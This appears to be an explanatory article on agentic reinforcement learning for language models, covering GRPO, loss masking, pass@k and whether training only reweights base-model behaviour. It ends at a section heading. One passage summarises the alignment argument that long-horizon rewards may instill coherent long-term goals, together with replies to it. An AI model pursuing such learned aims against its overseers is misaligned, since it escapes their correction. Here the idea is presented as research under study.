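# Environment interaction in agentic reinforcement learning as a source of new behavior

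## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and what is in dispute

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out long tasks with tools, such as a search engine or a command line, by rewarding successful attempts. Developers use it to build coding assistants, web-browsing agents and research agents. Much of the work is in the environments, the software settings where the agents practise. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

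Researchers disagree about what the training does to the model. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, distinguish two possibilities. Training may make an agent succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do, in which case the starting model limits what the agent can do and developers gain most by improving that model. Or training may enable the agent to do tasks that the starting model could not do at all. Reinforcement learning would then create new abilities, and perhaps also habits and aims that nobody could have found in the starting model.

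### The base model and the policy

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a vast fixed collection of text, largely from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this as a form of imitation. Developers commonly add a further round of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, on example prompts paired with good responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers a request, where a purely pretrained model may just continue the text.

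Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, so what the term covers varies between experiments. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used models that were only pretrained as the base for mathematics and instruction-tuned models for code. Zhai and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a model for mathematical reasoning, calls the pretrained version "Base" but starts reinforcement learning from its instruction-tuned successor, so the successor is the base model of that training run. This matters when someone credits reinforcement learning with a new ability, since an ability missing from the pretrained model may have come from instruction tuning.

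When a model is treated as a rule for acting, it is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each action after a given history. The actions are pieces of text that the model writes. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, it can make ten different attempts at one task, and some may succeed where others fail. Reinforcement learning uses these differences to train the model.

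### One training step

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. This number is an outcome reward, a score for the final result but not for the steps that led to it. For code, the program runs unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does) instead of comparing answers. Training aims to raise the average reward across the training tasks.

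Many of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the *DeepSeekMath* developers introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts with one another. One step runs as follows:

1. The current policy makes a group of independent attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Zhai and colleagues used 8.
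2. The verifier, the checking program, scores each attempt.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or roughly 1.7, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about 2.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. To keep the policy from changing abruptly, training limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes the policy for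 drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to score the separate steps of an attempt, points out that such a group provides no learning signal. The same is true when all eight succeed. The policy therefore learns nothing this way from a task it never solves, however many groups it samples, and much of the dispute stems from this.

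### From one answer to an episode

The mathematics problem is an example of single-turn reinforcement learning. The model writes one response, the verifier scores it, and the episode ends. Apart from the prompt, every token in the record came from the model.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It first runs the tests, and the environment returns an error message showing that a function that reads dates failed on an empty line of input. The agent opens the file, and the environment returns its contents. The agent edits the function to skip empty lines and runs the tests again. A different test now fails, because another part of the program relied on getting a blank date there. The agent changes its edit to return a blank date, reruns the tests, sees them pass and stops. The verifier runs its own tests only after the agent stops, and it returns a 1.

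Each text that the environment sends back after an action, such as the error message or the file contents, is an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is a trajectory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the loop in two lines:

a<sub>t</sub> ~ π(· | h<sub>t</sub>)

o<sub>t+1</sub> ~ P(· | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

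Here h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to turn t, which consists of the task and all earlier actions and observations. The policy π supplies the next action a<sub>t</sub>, and the environment, represented by P, supplies the next observation o<sub>t+1</sub>. Both are added to the history for the next turn. An interaction budget caps the number of turns. Training changes π but not P, so updating the model's weights does not alter how the test program reports a fault. The agent also sees only part of its surroundings. Before it opened the file, it knew only what was in the error message about the function. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues class agentic training as a partially observable decision process, and single-turn training as a decision process with one step.

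GRPO carries over to such episodes with little change. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same repair, the verifier scores the end state of each, and each attempt's advantage is its score relative to the group average. But as *VeriGate* notes, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In the example, the careless first edit is reinforced as much as the later correction. Some methods also score intermediate steps, though reliable step scores are hard to obtain for most agent tasks.

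### What the training loss leaves out

A trajectory contains both tokens the model wrote and tokens the environment inserted. Training code normally computes the loss, the quantity used to update the weights, only on the model's tokens, a practice called masking. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine, did this with an indicator that equals 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a token the search engine retrieved.

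Observation tokens are masked from the loss because the policy did not choose them, so rewarding or punishing it for them makes no sense as a policy update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, adds that a loss over the full text would teach the model to reproduce whatever rows the database returned. There is also a practical reason for masking. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the size of the weight updates when environments emit unexpected text that is not masked, and *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that rewards may collapse without masking.

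A masked observation, such as an error message, stays in the history, and every later action depends on it, but the model is not directly trained to predict it. Under the usual method, the content of an error message can therefore affect the weights only through the actions the model took in response and whether those actions ended in a reward. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes an exception, a method that deliberately trains the model to predict the feedback it receives, with no task reward.

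### Counting what a model can do

A single success rate cannot tell a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become steadier on old ones. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Say the base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 96%. If reinforcement learning lifts the success rate to 50%, pass@1 grows tenfold, while pass@64 rises only from about 96% to nearly 100%. The base model could already solve the problem, and training made it succeed more often. If the base model has no chance of solving a problem (p = 0), its pass@k is zero at any k, so a trained model that solves the problem even occasionally has gained an ability that repeated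 attempts by the base model could not have matched.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers record n attempts, count the c that succeed, and estimate pass@k as the chance that k attempts picked from those n include a success. The set of tasks that a policy solves at least once is its capability boundary, and the measured boundary depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row about 53% of the time, so 64 failures don't show that the model can't solve the task. For agents the number of turns also matters, and Zhai and colleagues extend the measure to Pass@(k,T), which allows each of the k attempts at most T rounds of interaction.

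### The argument and the reply to it

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k on single-turn tasks and concluded that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent but does not add reasoning that the base model lacked. They named multi-turn interaction with an environment as one way past that limit. The argument that agents are different has four steps.

1. Observations carry information that the base model lacks. No pretraining text could have contained the error message from a program that somebody wrote this morning. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two reinforcement-learning researchers whom VentureBeat quotes, expect data of this kind, which an agent generates by interacting with its environment, eventually to dwarf the data that people supply. The evidence on this step is in "What tool outputs add to a training episode".

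2. Training on trajectories that contain such information can therefore produce behavior that was not in the base model. "Whether trained agents solve tasks the base model cannot" asks if this happens, and "How untried behavior and knowledge of the environment get into the weights" asks by what route it could.

3. So the single-turn finding, that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model could already produce, does not carry over to agents. The finding itself is the subject of "What it means to say reinforcement learning only reweights". The test of whether it carries over begins with the pass@k comparisons for agents and continues in "How many ordinary steps make a trajectory the base model almost never produces".

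4. If training can create behavior, then training over long episodes may also instill goals. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that affecting the world over long periods requires a coherent agent with long-term aims, so enough training on such tasks is likely to create one. "Why long-horizon rewards might select for goal-directedness" examines the reasoning, and "What trained language models show about learned goals" the experiments.

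People who hold the opposing view can accept the first step and still reject the rest. A base model with the same tools reads the same error message, so the new information is available with or without training. Training changes the response to the message, and GRPO can reinforce only responses that the policy has already sampled. Masking keeps the observation out of the loss. On this account, an agent's training is reweighting over a longer text, and the conclusion from mathematics still holds. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book that covers the training of search and coding agents, titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

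The reply about goals is that reinforcement learning draws out a character the model already acquired in pretraining. Hubinger accepts this for small amounts of reinforcement learning, and in late 2025 he thought that models had still largely received only small amounts. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of his essay went further. The commenter granted that selection over long tasks will make agents somewhat more like optimizers, but doubted that it will ever be strong enough to overcome the mostly benign tendencies that pretraining leaves behind.

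The two camps do not always use terms the same way. Zhai and colleagues report that training enlarged the set of questions their search agent could solve, and describe the mechanism as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had.

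## What it means to say reinforcement learning only reweights

To say that reinforcement learning only reweights is to say that it only changes the probabilities of outputs the base model could already produce. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from single-turn training. Much of the disagreement is over what "could already produce" means, especially how many attempts the base model gets.

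### Base and trained models under repeated sampling

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions at many values of k. For mathematics, the base models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Other researchers had trained them with GRPO on two sets of problems. Yue and colleagues sampled each model up to 128 or 1,024 times per problem. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

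With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models passed them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared for code and for mathematics problems that include pictures.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it as training went on. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

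| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by three points. Yue and colleagues conclude that training narrows the capability boundary. The narrowing is small, and there is stronger evidence that the boundary did not grow. In shorter runs of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six ended within about two points of the base model's pass@256.

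A high pass@k in mathematics could come from lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the grade-school set, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

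Yue and colleagues' last check used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probabilities on average. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, lower than many of the base model's own answers. They take this to show that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning. However, the check covered only two problems, and a per-token average does not give the chance of sampling a correct answer.

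Pass@k does rise when a model learns from an outside source. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k measured. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning did not produce the same gain because there are so many possible texts that training can find rewarded answers only with pretraining steering the model toward sensible ones. An attempt far from what pretraining favors is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training reinforces answers the model was already inclined to give.

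### Amplifying what earlier training supplied

Qwen's developers have not disclosed all of its pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check whether that data included a given way of solving problems. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of open datasets. Three of the datasets contained worked mathematics problems. The solutions were written as code in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, each in a different style, and as prose in OpenMathInstruct2, so the format of an answer showed which dataset the model was imitating.

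The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. Within the first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats was answering only in the TinyGSM format. Its pass@1 rose most in the same period, and its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

Reinforcement learning usually moved the model to the format in which it was most accurate at the start, even when another format was more common. In one mixture, the model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and it moved to TinyGSM. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining made the model move to that format instead, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and its accuracy suffered. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a habit from pretraining that is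 not the best one available.

The gains went beyond format. A billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets, then trained with reinforcement learning only on grade-school problems, improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on a harder benchmark, MATH-500. Zhao and colleagues note that the models that improved most on MATH-500 had been pretrained on similar problems.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) asked what happens when the model has never learned the strategy it needs. They invented an arithmetic on eleven relabeled numbers so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not simply rely on the mathematics it knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on solutions that work forward from the start, another on solutions that work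 backward from the end, and a third on a random mixture. They then trained the copies with GRPO on longer problems.

Before reinforcement learning, all three copies solved about 80% of short problems. On longer problems, the forward-only copy leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Each improved only on the type of problem that suited its strategy. The mixed copy reached at least 95% on both types because training taught it which strategy to use for each problem. The researchers saw no new strategy appear in any run.

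Reinforcement learning also leaves a small and simple mark on the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the difference ΔW between the trained and the base weights and applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

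Each piece has rank 1, meaning that it responds to one pattern v in its input by adding one pattern u to its output. The number σ gives its strength. The researchers kept only the strongest piece, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. In experiments on eight models, the rebuilt models reached about 99% of the trained models' accuracy. That figure includes accuracy the base models already had, so the share of the gain recovered is somewhat lower.

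Supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much as reinforcement learning did, and the researchers needed many more pieces to recover the gains. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning brings out something already in the model, but it does not prove it, because a small change in the weights can make a particular output many times more likely.

### Reweighting as an equation

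Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give reweighting an exact form. Choose a trait that an output may have, such as containing code, and let s be 1 for outputs that have it and 0 for the rest. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's outputs. Let w be the new probability of an output divided by its old probability. One update then changes the trait level by

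ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

where Δs is any change in the score of the same output and the averages use the old probabilities. The derivation is short. The new trait level is the old-probability average of w(s + Δs). Because probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update, w averages 1, so E[ws] − E[s] is the covariance of w and s. What remains is E[w Δs]. Biologists know this as the Price equation, after George Price, who introduced it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies.

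The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when training raises the probability of outputs with the trait more than that of other outputs. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain code, and an update doubles the probability of each of those answers and multiplies that of every other answer by 0.75. The covariance is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the share of answers with code rises from 20% to 40%.

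The other term, transmission, is zero for any trait of the output itself. For example, whether a text contains code doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so Δs = 0. Transmission can be nonzero for traits inside the model, such as how strongly a text activates some internal feature, because the same text may produce different activations after an update. When the researchers tracked such features, they kept the term at zero by training only the layers above the one they measured.

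If no output has the trait, s is 0 everywhere, so the covariance is also 0. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that chooses among 16 fixed actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its chance of reward, and a trait that is correlated with quality but does not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and shrank when it was negative. A trait that no action had could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

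They then tested the equation on a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control run, each training prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain option. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, they gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints in turn, and measured how much its answers followed the hints.

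Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect in the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, which probably explains why the effect appeared between 25% and 50%. Training did not reward agreement with the hint itself, but agreeing answers were more often correct, so agreement increased along with correctness. In every condition, the change calculated from the covariance differed from the measured change by less than 0.033.

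The equation can account for a change only after it has happened, because computing w requires the model from both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues say that it cannot forecast a training run. The derivation does not involve reward, so the equation applies equally to supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

### How many attempts count

The toy policy had a fixed list of 16 actions, so a trait could be absent from it entirely. A language model instead chooses each token through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. Every string the model could write therefore has some probability before training starts, including correct solutions to problems it has never come close to solving. With no limit on the number of attempts, "training only changes the probabilities of outputs the base model could already produce" is true of every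 training method, including the distillation that, by Yue and colleagues' own measurements, gave a model new reasoning patterns.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct answer. They measured whether the base model succeeds within a few hundred or a thousand attempts. They also used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which at each step discards the least likely tokens, those that together hold roughly the last 5% of the probability. With this sampler, some strings cannot appear, but different settings would allow them.

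The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, training multiplies probabilities that were already above zero. No experiment on a softmax model could refute this, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The strong reading, which an experiment could refute, is that given some stated number of attempts, the base model would also have solved whatever the trained model solves.

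If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, its pass@1024 is about 0.1%, and it would need nearly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Suppose training raises the success rate to 50%. Under the weak reading, this counts as reweighting, just as a rise from 5% to 50% would. Under the strong reading with a limit of 1,024 attempts, the model has gained an ability.

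Yue and colleagues' results support the strong reading on benchmarks where the base model already did well when given many attempts. In their own training runs, the base model solved 67% to 96% of the problems at pass@256, depending on the benchmark, which leaves limited room for a trained model to solve more.

### Training that reached further

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) as arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even under extensive sampling. If so, the strong reading fails for those problems and the weak one is unaffected. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 decline over 450 training steps, but left open whether larger-scale training would eventually surpass the base model.

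Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that earlier experiments used the wrong tasks. If the base model already solves most of the problems given enough attempts, training gives it little incentive to learn anything new. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, the average can hide a gain on the hard ones. So they built a task in which they controlled what the model knew.

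The researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first wrote correct solutions with each function's definition in its prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on those solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did. Starting from this fine-tuned model, they applied reinforcement learning either to single functions or to nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested on functions held out of reinforcement learning and on deeper nesting than the model had practised.

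Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it near zero for three or more nested functions. When training included nested pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. A model trained on the same pairs with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct attempts, solved only 15% of the pairs and at most 2.6% of the problems with three functions.

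The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. For one or two functions, the gap between the base and trained models shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but for three or more it widened. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts.

That counts against the strong reading at a budget of about a thousand attempts, at least for this task. It doesn't count against the weak reading, and the gain arose in a fairly ordinary way. The base model could already solve pairs given enough attempts, so training had successes to reinforce. The model then applied what it learned from pairs to deeper nesting, where the base model rarely succeeded.

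The design leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning partly undid a habit that fine-tuning had just created. The first stage used about 116,000 examples, all with a single function, and more than half of the fine-tuned model's failures on three nested functions came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that a synthetic task may not capture real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate.

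Other experiments also indicate that training tasks must require combining skills if models are to learn to do so. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found strong gains on each, but these mostly did not carry over to problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure on combined problems to training that included none, and their own runs on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for models to learn to combine them.

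The model's prior knowledge also matters. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, practice on nested string functions raised accuracy on a number puzzle from about 17% to 35%, but only for a model that had already learned the puzzle's basic steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a small Llama model. When fine-tuning had first taught the separate skills, reinforcement learning on combined problems raised accuracy on a test labeled zero-shot from 21% to 37%. When fine-tuning had used combined problems from the start, the model reached only 17% on that test, though it did better on the others.

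Abdulsalam and colleagues followed the process in more detail, pretraining a small model from scratch so that they knew everything it had seen. The pretraining data were chains of simple rewriting steps, in which a fixed rule replaces a string with a letter or a letter with a string. They then used GRPO to train the model to reduce a long string to a target letter, rewarding only the final letter and the correct format. Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, and on the harder problems even the shortest solution made of simple steps was longer than that.

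The pretrained model solved 14 of 80 held-out problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote. Early in training, it improved mostly by using the simple steps more reliably. After about 5,000 iterations, it began to merge several steps into one. For instance, if the rules turned "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" into "a" directly. By about iteration 12,500, these merged steps outnumbered the simple ones, although the pretraining data had contained only simple steps.

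Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failed attempts. Rejection fine-tuning discards them and trains on whole successful attempts, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. If both successes in a group of eight contain an invalid shortcut, and so do all six failures, the updates cancel and the shortcut becomes no more likely. This is the covariance in Soubki and colleagues' equation, applied within one group, since a feature becomes more common only if it correlates positively with reward.

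They report the same kind of result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. After GRPO training, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

These results also refute the strong reading at the budgets tested. They don't show that training can reinforce a step that was never sampled, and Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the pretrained model as supplying weak ingredients that training builds up. In the rewriting task, the set of problems the pretrained model could solve also depended on the 256-token limit. The harder problems used the same rules as the easier ones and were out of reach mainly because the plain solution was too long. The pretrained model might have solved some of them with a higher limit, just as an agent might solve more tasks with a larger interaction budget.

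## What tool outputs add to a training episode

In the string-function and rewriting experiments, every token after the prompt came from the model. An agent's trajectory also contains text from its environment, which is the starting point for the argument that agents can learn new behavior. Writing out the probability of a whole trajectory shows which parts training can change.

### The probability of a trajectory

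A policy π produces a particular trajectory τ on a task x if it chooses each action in turn and the environment returns each observation. The probability is a product over the turns:

p<sub>π</sub>(τ | x) = ∏<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) · P(o<sub>t+1</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

In the program-repair example, the first π factor is the chance that the agent begins by running the tests. The first P factor is the chance that the tests then print that particular error message, which is close to 1 because a faulty program usually fails the same way each time. The last action has no observation after it, so its P factor is 1.

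Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from the same product and note that the environment's behavior does not depend on the model's weights. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the base policy therefore cancels every P factor:

p<sub>RL</sub>(τ | x) / p<sub>base</sub>(τ | x) = ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>RL</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>base</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)

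Suppose a research agent needs three actions, and the base policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Training raises these to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The search engine returns the page the agent needs 30% of the time. Including the search result, the trajectory's probability rises from 0.003 to 0.072, a factor of 24. If the engine returned the page only 1% of the time, both probabilities would be lower, but the factor would still be 24 because the engine's probability cancels out of the ratio. Zhu and colleagues use this cancellation to compare whole trajectories under a trained and a base model, adding up the differences in log-probability for the model's own responses with no term for the environment.

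The cancellation also explains masking. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of log p<sub>π</sub>(τ | x), the direction in which small changes to the weights make the trajectory more likely, and only the π factors contribute to this gradient. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter search agent answered 43.1% of questions exactly right, averaged over seven datasets, when they masked the retrieved text during training, and 34.3% when they did not.

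*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if the base policy gives nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take, any partial trajectory that can occur under the new policy can also occur under the base policy. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so no factor that is nonzero under the new policy becomes zero under the base policy. A softmax model always meets the condition, so the weak reading of "only reweights" is as true of agents as of single answers, and as hard to refute without a limit on attempts.

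When an episode includes tool outputs, training reweights the base model's behavior inside the environment, which can be very different from the text the model would write by itself. A base model writing alone could in principle produce a whole repair transcript, including the error message. But if the real message has 40 tokens and the model would guess each with probability one half, its chance of producing the message word for word is about one in a trillion. In the environment, the test program supplies the message, and the model only has to respond to it.

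### Comparing with a base model that has the same tools

A trained agent can therefore be compared with two base models, one without tools and one with the same tools, turn limit and stopping rules as the agent. An agent that far outperforms the first may be only slightly better than the second, which can also obtain the information the tools supply. The cancellation applies only to the second, because a base model without a search engine, for example, has no chance of seeing a real search result.

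Jin and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. Their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the seven datasets.

| | No search engine | With a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 30.4 with one automatic search; 20.6 or 23.9 with prompts to search while reasoning |
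| After reinforcement learning | 27.1 | 38.5 |

The trained search agent scored about 20 points higher than the untrained model without search. A single automatic search, using the question itself as the query, raised the untrained model's score by 12 points. The trained agent scored 8 points higher than that model and 15 to 18 points higher than untrained models that searched while reasoning. Reinforcement learning without a search engine also added 9 points. It gave the model no new documents to read, so some of the facts must already have been in the weights.

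The automatic search did worst on questions that need several facts. On one such dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 23.5%, slightly below the 25.0% of the untrained model without search, while the trained agent scored 41.4%. An agent that searches repeatedly can use the first result to decide what to look up next. The untrained model could also do this, but less well. These scores come from single attempts, so they don't show whether the untrained model would find the answers with many attempts.

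### Context, reward and updates

An observation can affect an agent by giving it context for later actions in the same episode, by affecting the reward, and through training updates to the actions that followed it.

An observation enters the model's context and changes what the model is likely to do next, without changing any weights. Zhang and colleagues divide tool calls into those that acquire information, such as opening a file, and those that change the environment, such as editing one. Both kinds can return useful observations. Later episodes start without this context.

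The reward carries much less information than the tool outputs. In the repair example, the error message about the empty line raises the reward if it leads the agent to the right edit, but the reward contains none of the message's wording.

Because GRPO gives every turn the same score, an action can also get credit for a lucky observation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a method that trains an agent's turns in reverse order, split the score for turn k into three parts:

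R − E[R] = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − E[R])

Here R is the reward the attempt received, and E[R] is the average reward over attempts. V is the expected reward given the agent's situation at the start of turn k, and Q is the expected reward after it takes its action in that turn. Only Q − V measures how good the action was.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts. In one attempt, an early search happens to return an excellent page, which raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. Its next action is careless and lowers the chance to 0.7, but the attempt still succeeds. The page contributed 0.6, the careless action −0.2 and the rest of the attempt 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Training therefore strongly reinforces the careless action, because the page was good enough to make up for it. Such errors tend to average out over many attempts, but this takes more attempts when the agent's observations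 vary a lot.

Ren and colleagues found signs that a search agent's chance of success changes mostly between turns. They trained a second network to estimate this chance at each token. Across 2,048 trajectories from one training run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in these estimates within a trajectory. Observations arrive only between turns, but part of the change may reflect the action the agent has just finished, so the figure does not isolate the effect of observations.

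Tool outputs also affect learning through updates to the actions that follow them. GRPO raises or lowers π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), the probability of an action given the history, which includes earlier observations. If the agent edits the program to skip empty lines after seeing the error message and the attempt succeeds, training makes that edit more likely after a history containing such a message. The update can also change how the model processes the message, even though the message's tokens have no loss, because the network runs over them when computing the edit's probability. The model may learn a general habit, such as checking for empty input when a date function fails, or one specific to that program.

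Learning from tool outputs works properly only if training uses the history the agent actually saw. Li and colleagues note that many systems shorten or summarize the history while the agent is acting, but compute the update with the full record. The update then applies partly to situations the agent was never in. They compared the probabilities of the same tokens in the two settings, where a ratio of 1 means a match. With GRPO on mathematics, the ratio began at 0.89 and reached 0.97 after 30 training steps. On question answering with search, it began near 0.80 and had reached only 0.83 after 14 steps.

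### A password among 1,024

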